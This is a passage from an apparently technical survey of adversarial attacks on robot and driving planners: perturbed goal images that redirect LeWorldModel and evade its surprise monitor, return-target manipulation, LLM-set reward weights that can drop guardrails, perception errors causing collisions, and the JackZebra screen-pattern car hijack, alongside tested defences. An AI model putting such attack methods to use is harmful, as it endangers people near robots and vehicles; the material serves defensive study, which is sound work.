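The main experiment used 300 Push-T episodes with a false goal 17 pixels from the true one, about twice the maximum distance that counts as success. Each attacked run had a clean counterpart with the same starting scene and random seeds.

| Goal image | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.0% |
| Altered by up to 1/255 | 79.0% |
| Altered by up to 2/255 | 62.0% |
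| Altered by up to 4/255 | 32.3% |
| Altered by up to 8/255 | 21.3% |
| Genuine picture of the false goal | 18.3% |
| Random noise of up to 8/255 | 87.7% |

An invisible change of 4/255 to the goal image causes a loss of 54.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 60.7), which is most of the loss that a visibly wrong image would cause. Random noise with twice the budget causes no loss, so the effect depends on the direction of the change. A fresh rendering of the true goal gave 85.3%, which rules out the rendering process as the cause.

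The block's final position is evidence that the attack redirected the planner rather than only degrading its performance. The share of episodes in which the block finished nearer the false goal than the true one rose from 6% at 1/255 to 65% at 8/255. This is a lenient test, but a stricter one is available for 50 of the episodes at 4/255. In 15 of them, the clean run succeeded, the attacked run failed, and the block finished close enough to the false goal to count as reaching it. An attacker limited to 4/255 could therefore expect to make the planner fail in most episodes and to move the block to the false goal in perhaps a third of them.

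Tests with other false goals show that making a task fail is easier than redirecting it. When the false block was 35 pixels away, a budget of 4/255 made the independent network place the block nearer the false position in only 24% of scenes, yet planning success still fell to 25.0%. A partial shift is enough to cause failure because an error of nine pixels already counts as one. When the false goal was a block rotated by 45 degrees, a budget of 8/255 reduced success to 25.3%, but the block ended nearer the false pose in only 47% of episodes.

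#### Other tasks

Bhosikar and colleagues repeated the goal-image attack on the three other standard LeWorldModel tasks, with 250 episodes each. In Two-Room an agent moves between two rooms, in Reacher a two-jointed arm moves into a given pose, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube.

| Task | Unaltered goal | 4/255 | 8/255 | Genuine picture of the false goal | Noise at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
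| Two-Room | 86.0% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% | 87.2% |
| Reacher | 61.2% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 60.4% |
| Cube | 70.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% | 70.8% |

The attack did the least damage on Cube, although it affected the encoder there as strongly as on any other task, closing 97% of the squared latent distance to the false goal at 8/255. The damage was smaller because the cube started close enough to its goal in 73.2% of episodes, so the planner could often succeed by not moving it. Even in those episodes, the false goal lowered success from 81.4% to 62.3%. In the 67 episodes where the cube had to move, the planner succeeded 38.8% of the time without the attack and 28.4% with it. With so few episodes, that difference could be due to chance.

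The Reacher tests also showed that the planner can fail without an attacker. A standalone renderer drew the checkered floor slightly differently from the training images. With the arm in the same pose, this difference changed the latent state more than a real arm movement of 23 degrees did. Using such an image as the goal, with the arm in the correct pose, reduced success from 56.0% to 27.3%. The researchers switched to real frames from the dataset for the attack itself. An honest user who photographs the goal under slightly different conditions might reduce success as much as an attacker would.

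#### The live camera

The same perturbation also works when the attacker leaves the goal image clean and instead alters every camera frame that the planner encodes when it replans. If each frame makes the block appear 17 pixels to the right, a planner that moves the apparent block onto the goal leaves the real one 17 pixels to the left of it. Push-T success fell to 35.3% at 4/255 and 25.3% at 8/255, while noise again had no effect. In Two-Room, success fell from 86.0% to 46.4% at 4/255.

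*ReRoGCRL* (2023) defines the two attacks jointly for agents trained to reach goals. The attacker has one budget for falsifying the state and another for falsifying the goal. The agent acts on the false state and goal, while the environment continues to follow the true ones. Attacks that redirect an agent through false observations are older than JEPA planners. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018), small changes to a game screen made an agent aim for the centre fifth of its opponent's score line.

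A false goal does not change the planner's estimate of the current scene, as a false camera image would, so a guardrail that protects people nearby would still receive correct information. The attacker can therefore cause only harm that the guardrails do not cover, or harm for which reaching the goal outweighs the penalty.

#### Why the monitor misses the goal image

LeWorldModel has one built-in signal, called surprise, that might help detect an attack. It is the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the next frame. In the original tests, surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but a sudden colour change had no significant effect.

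Bhosikar and colleagues tested surprise as an alarm on 498 clips, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean clips. The alarm detected every clip in which the attacker altered a single frame, because the block appeared to jump and surprise rose at least 23-fold. When the attacker altered all the frames consistently, the false block moved as smoothly as a real one, so surprise rose only three- to sixfold and the alarm detected between 44% and 59% of the clips.

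The alarm cannot detect a false goal image, because it measures surprise by comparing predictions with observations, and the predictor never predicts the goal. Auditing the model does not help either, since the attack leaves the developers' released weights unchanged. The goal-image attack is therefore harder to detect than the camera attack. It is also easier to carry out, because it needs one change before the episode begins.

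#### What limits the result

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They could read the encoder's weights, although that is realistic for a published model. They altered digital images directly rather than putting anything in front of a physical camera. They also rendered the false scene with the simulator, whereas an outsider would have to construct a convincing version of it. It is not yet known whether the attack works without the weights or transfers from one encoder to another.

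Everything also took place in simulated tasks with no guardrails, so the Push-T result is good evidence of redirection but not of harm.

Related planners probably share LeWorldModel's weakness, because they also minimise a distance to an encoded goal. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) reshapes that distance to better reflect how long the agent would need to reach the goal. In a maze task, its best version raised planning success to 63%, from 54% with a standard JEPA. The paper does not test attacks, but nothing in the change makes the planner less likely to pursue a false goal than a true one, so better planning should also make it better at reaching an attacker's goal.

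### Planners that take a target return

Some systems take a target return instead of a goal image. The target return is the total reward that the user wants from an episode. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to output actions from the desired return and the past states and actions. At run time, the user sets the target, and after each action the system reduces it by the reward received. A Decision Transformer predicts actions rather than searching for them, so it is not strictly an optimisation-based planner, but its target return is a conditioning input in the same sense as a goal image. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal Decision Transformer as a family of policies, from which the target selects one.

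*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Decision Diffuser, a version that is closer to planning. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a sequence of future states remains. At each step a network estimates the noise both with and without the desired condition, and the system amplifies the difference to push the plan towards that condition. A second network works out which action leads to the next state in the plan. The system executes that action, observes and plans again. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 in training, so the user asks for the best possible behaviour by setting the return to 1.

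The Decision Diffuser can also take constraints as conditions. In one example, some training paths end inside a large circle and others end outside a smaller one, and the trained model can combine the two constraints to produce paths that end between the circles. Such a constraint makes a poor guardrail because it enters through the same channel as the goal, so an attacker who controls that channel can leave it out. Even if the constraint stays in, the model has only learned to produce plans like those that met it in training, and the sampling procedure does not reject a plan that violates it.

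#### Mistaking luck for skill

Return conditioning can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure gain of 1 and a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise. The bet's expected value is

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8,$$

so the sure gain is better by 9. Now a user asks for a return of 10. In the training data, only bets ever returned 10. If a share *q* of the recorded choices were bets, then

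$$P(\text{bet} \mid \text{return} = 10) = \frac{0.1\,q}{0.1\,q + 0 \times (1-q)} = 1.$$

With a target of 10, the agent bets every time, even if bets were rare in the data. With a target of 1, it takes the sure gain. An attacker who changes the target from 1 to 10 therefore reduces the owner's return by an average of 9 per decision, without altering the model or the observation. An optimiser that correctly maximises expected return takes the sure gain and has no such target for an attacker to change.

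*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the failure in a similar game with three actions. One action always returns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. Among the recorded plays that returned exactly 1, two-thirds came from the safe action and one-third came from lucky results on a gamble that returns −2.5 on average. A planner that is given a target of 1 and copies those plays will average 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17. A Decision Transformer trained on 100,000 steps of this game scored −0.02 at best, while a standard method that estimates the value of each action scored 1.0. More data cannot help, because the proportion of lucky plays stays the same.

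They also proved when an agent of this kind can reliably deliver what the user asks for. With unlimited data, it can do so exactly when

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, \text{target}),$$

which means that learning that the target was reached tells us nothing more about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The bet violates this condition. The chance of winning is 0.1 for anyone who bets, but 1 among those who bet and received 10. In deterministic tasks the condition always holds, and Paster and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem.

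Their remedy, ESPER, groups recorded episodes so that an episode's group does not depend on luck, and trains the agent on each group's average return. It earned the full 1.0 in the gambling game. In a simplified version of the puzzle 2048, it won up to about 80% of games, compared with roughly 60% for ordinary return conditioning. However, ESPER also gives whoever sets the target more reliable control over the agent's returns. In the gambling game it could produce average returns anywhere from −5 to 1, so an attacker could make the agent average −5 by setting that as the target.

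Ordinary return conditioning follows its target less closely. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that the returns a Decision Transformer achieves can differ greatly from the target, apparently because the network uses little of the target's information. This makes it harder for an attacker to redirect the policy precisely, but it also makes the owner's own settings less reliable. Targets far above any return in the training data are a further risk because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, training does not constrain how the policy responds to them.

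### Turning instructions into costs

Most people would rather give a robot an instruction than a picture or a number. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built a system in which a language model translates the instruction into an objective and an MPC planner optimises it. GPT-4 first expands a request such as "sit down" into a detailed description of the movement. A second call to GPT-4 turns the description into code that sets the parameters of this reward:

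$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big).$$

Each *r*ᵢ measures how far the robot is from a desired condition, and *n*ᵢ turns that into a penalty that is zero when the condition holds. If the goal is for the robot to raise its body, for instance, *r* is its current height minus the desired height ψ. The researchers wrote the list of available terms in advance, and the language model chooses the values of ψ and the weights *w*.

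The system solved 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand. A comparison system, in which the language model chose from ready-made skills, solved 50%. The system also pushed and grasped objects with a real robot arm.

The safety claim assumes a fixed objective, but in this design the wording of the instruction determines what the planner minimises, even though the optimiser and the list of terms stay the same. Like LeCun's configurator, the language model could set the weight of a guardrail on the list to zero.

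Preventing the language model from changing the guardrail only partly solves the problem. In the earlier corridor example, the robot avoided the person in corridor A because A cost 28 and the longer corridor B cost 15. If an instruction stresses speed and the language model multiplies the weight on length by 10, the costs become 10 × 10 + 18 = 118 for A and 10 × 14 + 1 = 141 for B. The robot now takes A, even though the guardrail hasn't changed. Any multiplier above 4.25 has this effect. Designers can prevent this with a hard limit, or by bounding the weights that the language model may choose.

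Yu and colleagues found accidental mistranslations, though they did not test malicious instructions. When they skipped the step that describes the movement and asked the robot hand to open a drawer, the language model often rewarded an open drawer but left out the term for bringing the hand to the handle. That mistake only makes the task fail. Omitting a safety term would be more serious, and the planner could not detect the omission.

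The fixed list of terms limits what both users and attackers can ask for. Yu and colleagues say it makes the system more stable but less flexible, and they suggest research into how language models could reliably design whole reward functions. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) is one example of continued research on reward design by language models. If a language model can write any reward function, it can also write a harmful one, and the planner inherits the weaknesses of the model that interprets its instructions. Attacks on language models that directly control robots show how much these weaknesses matter.

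### Restricting and checking goals

The simplest defence is to accept only goals from an approved list. The owner can sign the approved images cryptographically, so that changing a pixel by even one brightness level invalidates the signature. An attacker can then at most select the wrong goal from the list. This suits a factory robot with twenty tasks, but it prevents users from asking for something new, which is the main attraction of goal images. It also does not protect against a harmful goal that somebody has approved.

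For planners that must accept new images, Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the latent states of the goal image and the first camera frame, but they did not test this. The comparison could catch a goal image that shows the wrong room or lacks a wall. Their attack would be much harder to catch, because it changes little except the block's position, which a legitimate goal also changes. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the user wanted the block.

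One way to use that knowledge is to show the user what the encoder registered. LeWorldModel's developers trained a decoder that reconstructs a picture of the scene from the 192-number latent state. If the picture showed the block 17 pixels from where the user had put it, the user could cancel the task. This check is also untested, and the decoder loses fine detail. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for a perturbation that misleads the planner but leaves the decoded picture looking right.

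The same difficulty applies to the other defences that Bhosikar and colleagues name, such as smoothing the image, rounding its brightness values or training the encoder on attacked images. Smoothing and rounding may erase a perturbation not designed to survive them, but attackers have often broken such defences by designing attacks to get around them. The researchers therefore recommend testing any defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

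Numerical targets are easy to cap. An owner can refuse any target return above the best average that the training data support, which is 1 in the betting example. The cap has to use averages because the highest single return on record is 10, and a target of 10 makes the agent bet.

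## Attacks through what the planner observes

A planner with the right goal can still do harm if its observation is false, because it may make a sensible plan for a scene that does not exist.

### A good plan for the wrong scene

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a person 32 metres ahead. Its planner looks for the gentlest constant braking that stops the car two metres short. If *v* is the speed and *d̂* the estimated distance to the person, that braking is

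$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(\hat d - 2)}.$$

With the correct distance, the planner brakes at 3.75 m/s². If an attacker makes the person appear 42 metres away, it brakes at 2.81 m/s². The ride is smoother and the predicted gap is still two metres, so the plan satisfies the guardrail. However, the planned stopping point is now eight metres beyond the person, and the car hits them at

$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 2.81 \times 32} \approx 6.7 \text{ metres per second.}$$

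The solver found the best plan for the distance it was given, nobody altered the guardrail, and the world model accurately predicted how the car would slow down. A more precise solver would not help, because it would optimise for the same false distance.

Replanning helps only if the planner observes the true distance again in time to stop. With brakes capable of 8 m/s², the car can still stop if more than 4.3 metres remain, so the attacker has to maintain the ten-metre error for about 2.4 seconds. During that time each new plan is consistent with the last, because every frame contains the same error. The camera attack on LeWorldModel likewise shifted the block in every frame.

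### Small perception errors that cause collisions

An error of under two metres would be harmless in this example because the safety margin would absorb it. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023), an early study at the self-driving company Five AI, showed that much smaller errors are harmful in other situations. In the system studied, a detector lists the surrounding vehicles, a tracker links the detections over time, and a planner chooses the car's motion. The researchers altered the detector's list by moving, rotating or deleting a vehicle, and left the sensor data unchanged.

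They searched for the errors that looked best on a standard measure of perception quality but still made the car break a driving rule:

$$\text{maximise } m(\hat y, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad r(\tau) < 0.$$

Here *y* is the true sequence of scenes and *ŷ* is the perceived one. The score *m* is 1 for perfect perception, and *r* is negative if the resulting drive τ breaks the rule, for example by causing a collision.

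The search first deletes one vehicle's detections at a time, for the whole drive, to find which deletions cause a collision. For each of those vehicles, it then shortens the gap in detection to the minimum that still causes a collision. Finally, it restores some of the missing detections with small random errors in position and angle, and keeps a change only if the quality score rises and the car still crashes. The attacker doesn't need the planner's code, but does need a simulator to repeat the drive.

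Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in the driving simulator CARLA. One was optimisation-based, and the other followed a set path using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping distance from the car ahead. Before the search, they tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collisions in any of the five scenarios. The search still found collisions in all five. The table gives the results for a quality score that penalises long gaps in detection.

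| Planner and scenario | Missed detections | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation-based: overtaking | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m |
| Optimisation-based: right turn | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m |
| Optimisation-based: left turn | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m |
| Driver model: following a car | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m |
| Driver model: following a car that overtakes | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m |

The errors were concentrated when the cars were close together. Most of the error sequences scored better than 99% of the detector's results on real driving data, so a developer who checked only perception quality would have seen nothing wrong. These figures show how small a harmful error can be, but not how often an attack would succeed.

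When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to the harmful errors, most of the collisions soon disappeared. Such errors may therefore be rare in ordinary driving. The earlier test with random samples could easily have missed them, because a run of 100 samples without a collision only rules out failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. The study did not construct camera images or objects that would cause these exact errors, so it remains unclear whether an attacker could produce them in practice.

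Much other research studies attacks on perception without tracing their effects on the planner. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists 29 adversarial attacks on visual perception, all of which target components such as object detectors and trackers. One of these attacks intercepts the camera data before the operating system processes it, which would give an attacker the access that digital perturbations require. But fooling a detector doesn't necessarily cause an accident, and the 2023 results show that the size of a perception error is a poor predictor of its effect on the plan.

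### Policies that denoise their actions

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, attacked diffusion policies, robot controllers that learn by imitating human demonstrations. Like the Decision Diffuser, a diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps, but it produces actions directly and conditions every step on the camera image. The robot carries out the first few actions, then repeats the process with a new image.

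This looks much like MPC, but the policy does not compare action sequences using a cost that its designers wrote. Denoising instead moves a random sequence towards those that a demonstrator would probably have produced in the scene shown. One could call the negative log-probability

$$-\log p(a \mid o)$$

an implicit cost of action sequence *a* given observation *o*, but it measures only resemblance to the demonstrations. It has no separate guardrail term, and changing the image can change all of it, whereas a false image cannot lift an explicit speed limit.

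To attack the whole denoising chain, an attacker would have to calculate how a change in the image affects the result through every step. Chen and colleagues found this slow and attacked a single step instead. In training, the network learns to identify the noise that the trainers have added to a demonstrated action sequence. The attacker looks for a small image change δ that makes it do this badly:

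$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.03} \; \mathbb{E}_k \big\| \epsilon_\theta(a + \epsilon_k,\, k,\, o + \delta) - \epsilon_k \big\|^2.$$

Here ε*ₖ* is the noise added at step *k*, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of it. The limit of 0.03 is about eight brightness levels. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a bad action sequence and *minimises* the same error for it, so that denoising favours that sequence.

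In a simulated task where a robot arm lifts a block, the targeted attack took about 1.3 seconds per decision and cut success from 100% to 2%. Attacking the full chain took about 67 seconds and left success at 52%. On another task, moving a can, the targeted attack cut success from 92% to zero, while random noise left it at 88%. The attacker can also prepare a single perturbation in advance and add it to every frame, which reduced success on the can task to 8%.

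Printed patterns placed on the simulated table had less consistent effects. A patch covering about 5% of the image cut success on the can task from 98% to 16% for one type of network, but the same network still lifted the block every time. On a difficult task that involves hanging up a tool, an optimised patch cut another network's success from 86% to 2%, but a patch of random noise cut it to 12%, so most of the drop did not depend on optimising the patch.

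These experiments are evidence that the attacks degrade the robot's performance. Even in the targeted attacks, where the attacker's chosen action was just the maximum value in every dimension, the researchers measured whether the task failed, not whether the robot took that action. Each success rate is based on 50 simulated runs.

### Planners that score candidate paths

Many newer driving systems generate or store a set of candidate paths, score each one with a neural network and follow the best. They resemble optimisation-based planners, except that they search a fixed list. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such systems. One of them, GTRS-Dense, scores 16,384 paths, partly by predicting whether each would cause a collision or leave the road. These predictions act as safety checks, but they are learned and depend on the same camera features as the rest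 of the score.

The DERAIL attack changes only the front camera image, by up to 8/255 per pixel. It pushes the chosen path forwards, sideways or towards sudden braking. Selecting the highest-scoring path gives no useful gradient, so the attacker uses an average of all the candidate paths, weighted towards the high-scoring ones. The attack takes one to two seconds per image and requires access to the model's weights.

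The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault. The scenes come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving.

| Planner | Learned safety predictions in the score | No attack | Diffusion-policy attack | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | No | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | No | 11.3% | 17.9% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | Yes | 9.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
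| GTRS-Dense | Yes | 7.9% | 7.5% | 25.8% |

The diffusion-policy attack, which Bouzidi and colleagues adapted from the 2024 work, used the same budget and optimisation procedure but did less damage because it makes the denoising inaccurate without favouring unsafe paths. A large disturbance in the encoder's output is harmless if the same path still gets the highest score. A third attack moved that output as far as possible from its normal value and left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0%.

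Of the attacks described so far, this one comes closest to the kind of harm LeCun's claim concerns, because two of the planners had terms meant to prevent the collisions that followed. Those terms offered limited protection. GTRS-Dense had the fewest collisions under attack, but GTRS-Aug had more than DiffusionDrive, which has no such terms. LeCun's claim is about hard constraints, whereas these safety terms were learned scores that other terms could outweigh, so the result does not refute it. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a separate safety filter after the scoring step. The filter would help only if the attacker could not also falsify its input.

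Another attack in the paper pasted a single optimised patch onto other vehicles in the recorded images. Collision rates rose from 1.3% to 13.6% for DiffusionDrive, but only from 0.7% to 2.9% for GTRS-Dense. The paper calls this a physical attack, but the patch was added digitally. The reported "attack success rates" are less informative than the collision rates, because a random patch counted as successful in 42% to 55% of cases while causing almost no additional collisions. NAVSIM evaluates a planned path against recorded traffic that does not react, so these figures do not show whether replanning would have prevented the collisions.

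### Redirecting a car to another destination

An attacker who wants to choose where the victim's car goes has to influence it for much longer. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called JackZebra, in which the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the attacking car. The screen shows patterns that make the victim's driving system steer left, steer right or go straight.

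The attackers prepare patterns for five steering angles between 18 degrees left and 18 degrees right. They optimise each one against difficult backgrounds and sensor readings, so that it keeps working when the scene changes. During the drive, a rear camera shows where the victim is, and the attacker's software calculates the steering correction

$$\Delta\phi = -k_l\, l - k_\theta\, \Delta\theta.$$

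Here *l* is the victim's sideways distance from the attacker's route, Δθ is the difference between its heading and the direction of that route, and the two *k*'s are fixed weights. The screen then shows the pattern whose effect is closest to this correction. If the victim turns too little, the next correction is larger. This feedback allows the attack to work even though the victim's steering moved in the intended direction only about three-quarters of the time after a change of pattern.

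Sun and colleagues tested JackZebra in CARLA on 13 ordinary routes, each with three alternative routes chosen by the attacker. A hijack succeeded if the victim came within about six metres of the attacker's destination. They attacked two driving systems: SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, and TCP, which uses a smaller image network. Against each system, the attack succeeded on 34 of the attacker's 39 routes. Longer hijacks were harder because the victim kept trying to return to its own route. On routes with three junctions, the attack succeeded on 10 of 13 for each system. Patterns designed for one version of TCP also worked on two others whose weights the attacker had not used, keeping those versions on the attacker's route for 79% to 100% of its length.

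Both systems predict the car's future positions directly from the camera image and navigation data, without minimising an explicit cost. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about optimisation-based planners.

The evidence from outside the simulator is much weaker. Sun and colleagues tested the patterns indoors, using a small model car that followed another with a phone as its screen. The left pattern produced an average steering angle of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the right pattern produced 13.1 degrees to the right in one room and 10.0 in another. The patterns therefore work through a real camera, but the test did not include a hijack, because the victim was set to go straight and had no destination or route to return to. On a real road, the attacker would also have to stay about 12 metres ahead through traffic and junctions. The main evaluation does not include a lead car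 with its screen off, so it's unclear how often the victim would have followed the car ahead anyway.

JackZebra redirects the victim vehicle with hardly any traffic violations. The attacker switches the screen off at red lights, and the vehicle ran none of the seven it met, although it failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. This driving would not have triggered a guardrail against collisions, even if the destination was dangerous for the passenger.

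### Training and filtering

Developers can make a network less sensitive to perturbed inputs by training it on them. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbations the trainer can find. Zhang and colleagues' training penalty follows the same idea, and it protected their simulated walker well against deliberate attacks. However, the walker's policy received joint positions and speeds rather than camera images.

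Training with ordinary image variations is a less convincing defence. GTRS-Aug, which was trained this way, lost the least driving quality when Bouzidi and colleagues tested their patch on one driving log. Over all the logs, however, its collision rate rose from 2.6% to 9.1%, a larger increase than for either of the other two GTRS planners.

Another option is to clean the image before the planner uses it. Sun and colleagues tried a filter that blurs areas with unusually sharp contrasts, which are typical of adversarial patches. On 14 routes with one junction, it reduced successful hijacks from 13 to 9 and added about 11 milliseconds per frame. The protection was weaker than these counts suggest, because in four of the five failed hijacks the victim followed at least 98% of the attacker's route and drifted off only near the end. The filter might have been less effective still if the attackers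 had redesigned their patterns to get around it.

### Smoothing with a certificate

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question about an image, such as whether somebody is in the lane. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the majority answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies give that answer, no change to the image can reverse it as long as the length of the change is below

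$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, heavy noise of σ = 0.5 and 99% agreement give R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing each of them by 8/255 gives a change of length

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2,$$

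which is about ten times what the certificate covers. Spread evenly over the image, the guaranteed amount is only about three-quarters of one brightness level per number. The guarantee is much more useful against changes confined to a few pixels. Raising σ increases R only if the network still gives consistent answers, and heavy noise hides the details it needs. The system also has to run the network many times per frame. Even then, the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

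### Redundant sensors

An attacker who can falsify one sensor may not be able to falsify three. The protection this gives can depend as much on how the planner combines the readings as on the number of sensors. In the braking example, suppose two sensors report the true distance of 32 metres and a third reports 42. If the planner averages the readings, it gets 35.3 metres. The 3.3-metre error exceeds the two-metre margin, and the car hits the person at 3 metres per second. If the planner uses the median instead, the false reading has no effect.

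Taking the middle value fails if the attacker can falsify two sensors consistently. Sun and colleagues cite one attack that caused matching errors in a camera and in lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They also cite an attack that fed the lidar false signals that agreed with the camera image. These attacks show that different kinds of sensor do not necessarily fail independently.

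Checking the car's position against its intended route could help against JackZebra. Both systems attacked already had satellite positioning, so a monitor could have stopped the car or alerted the passenger after a wrong turn without any new sensor. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing the camera with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors, but did not test this. The attacker could still take the car some distance before the monitor detected the deviation, and ordinary detours would cause false alarms.

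### Separating what the robot controls

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) modifies LeWorldModel so that irrelevant movement in the image affects the plan less. It divides the world model's 192-number latent state into 128 numbers for what the robot can control and 64 for everything else.

The training enforces this division. One network has to work out the robot's action from two successive values of the controllable part. A second network tries to do the same from the uncontrollable part, and the training pushes the encoder to make that impossible. The world model predicts the controllable part using the action and the uncontrollable part without it. At run time, the planner measures the distance to the goal using only the controllable part:

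$$C = \sum_{k} \big\| \hat z^{\,c}_k - z^{\,c}_{\text{goal}} \big\|.$$

The researchers tested the model with coloured rectangles moving along the edges of the image, where they did not cover the task. The training data for all the tested models included such rectangles. The table compares CF-JEPA with LeWorldModel and with SMWM, which also learns to infer actions but doesn't divide the latent state.

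| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWorldModel, two rectangles | SMWM, two rectangles | CF-JEPA, two rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% | 61% | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T | 96% | 78% | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Cube | 74% | 81% | 42% | 84% | 85% |
| Two-Room | 87% | 95% | 33% | 98% | 95% |

With two rectangles, SMWM does about as well as CF-JEPA on three of the four tasks, so inferring actions accounts for most of the improvement over LeWorldModel on those tasks. The division matters more on Reacher and in busier scenes. With 64 rectangles on Push-T, SMWM succeeded 27% of the time and CF-JEPA 57%. The drawback is lower success on clean images, by 25 percentage points on Reacher and 18 on Push-T. The Cube result is weak evidence about perception, because Byrd and colleagues found that planning on Cube succeeded just as often with the robot out of the camera's view.

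The rectangles moved at random, which is a harmless disturbance, and there is little reason to expect the same protection against a deliberate attack. The camera attack on LeWorldModel changed the apparent position of the block, which belongs in the controllable part because the robot can push it. An attacker who can read the encoder's weights could target that part directly.

The division could also make a guardrail less effective. A person walking past a robot is not under its control, so training would tend to place them in the uncontrollable part, which the planner ignores. Byrd and colleagues acknowledge that their model would need extending to handle a person working next to the robot. A guardrail against hitting people would also have to use the uncontrollable part, which would again expose the planner to some of the disturbances the division was meant to remove.

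## How errors and backdoors in the learned model mislead the planner

Even without an attacker, a planner with the right goal and an accurate observation can choose a bad plan, because its learned model may be wrong about what the plan would do. A search for the lowest predicted cost finds some plans that are good and others that only look good because the model is wrong about them.

### Why a search finds the model's errors

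Suppose all candidate plans have the same true cost and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount that averages zero. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which is the one whose cost the model underestimates most, so the estimate for the chosen plan is too low on average. This effect is called the optimiser's curse.

Its size is easy to bound. Let *e*₁ to *e*_N be the underestimates for *N* plans, each Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive *t*,

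$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i e_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t \max_i e_i}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t e_i}\big] = N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and choosing the *t* that gives the tightest bound yields

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e_i\big] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

*LeWorldModel*'s planner scores 9,000 candidates per plan, which makes this about 4.3σ. Quadrupling the number of candidates raises it only to 4.6σ, whereas doubling σ doubles it.

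The inequality holds even if the errors are correlated, but the largest error comes close to the bound only if they are independent. With 9,000 independent errors, the expected largest error is about 3.8σ. An error that all plans share shifts every cost equally, so it does not change their ranking. If 90% of the error variance were shared, the bound would fall to √0.1 × 4.3σ, or about 1.3σ. Similar plans pass through similar predicted states, so they probably share some of their error, and 4.3σ is probably too high for a fixed set of candidates.

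Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Search or Scoring?* that the true cost of the chosen plan exceeds the lowest available by at most 2σ√(2 ln *N*) on average, where *N* is the number of candidate plans and σ is the scale of the model's errors in estimating their costs. The proof assumes that the candidates were chosen independently of those errors. The cross-entropy method (CEM) breaks this assumption because each round samples near the plans that scored well in the last, so the search can move towards regions where the model underestimates a plan's cost. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that minimising the latent distance to a goal does not keep a plan near the actions in the training data, so the search may end up where σ is much larger than measured.

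Guardrails that depend on predictions have the same problem. Suppose 9,000 plans all exceed a hard limit by three standard deviations of the model's error. Each has a 0.135% chance of appearing permissible, so if the errors are independent, about 12 will. A planner that searches thousands of dangerous plans can therefore find one that passes, even if the check catches 99.9% of them.

### From model exploitation to Diffuser

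This problem is called model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) lists remedies that researchers have tried, including models that estimate their own uncertainty, shorter predicted sequences, and repeated retraining on data from the current controller.

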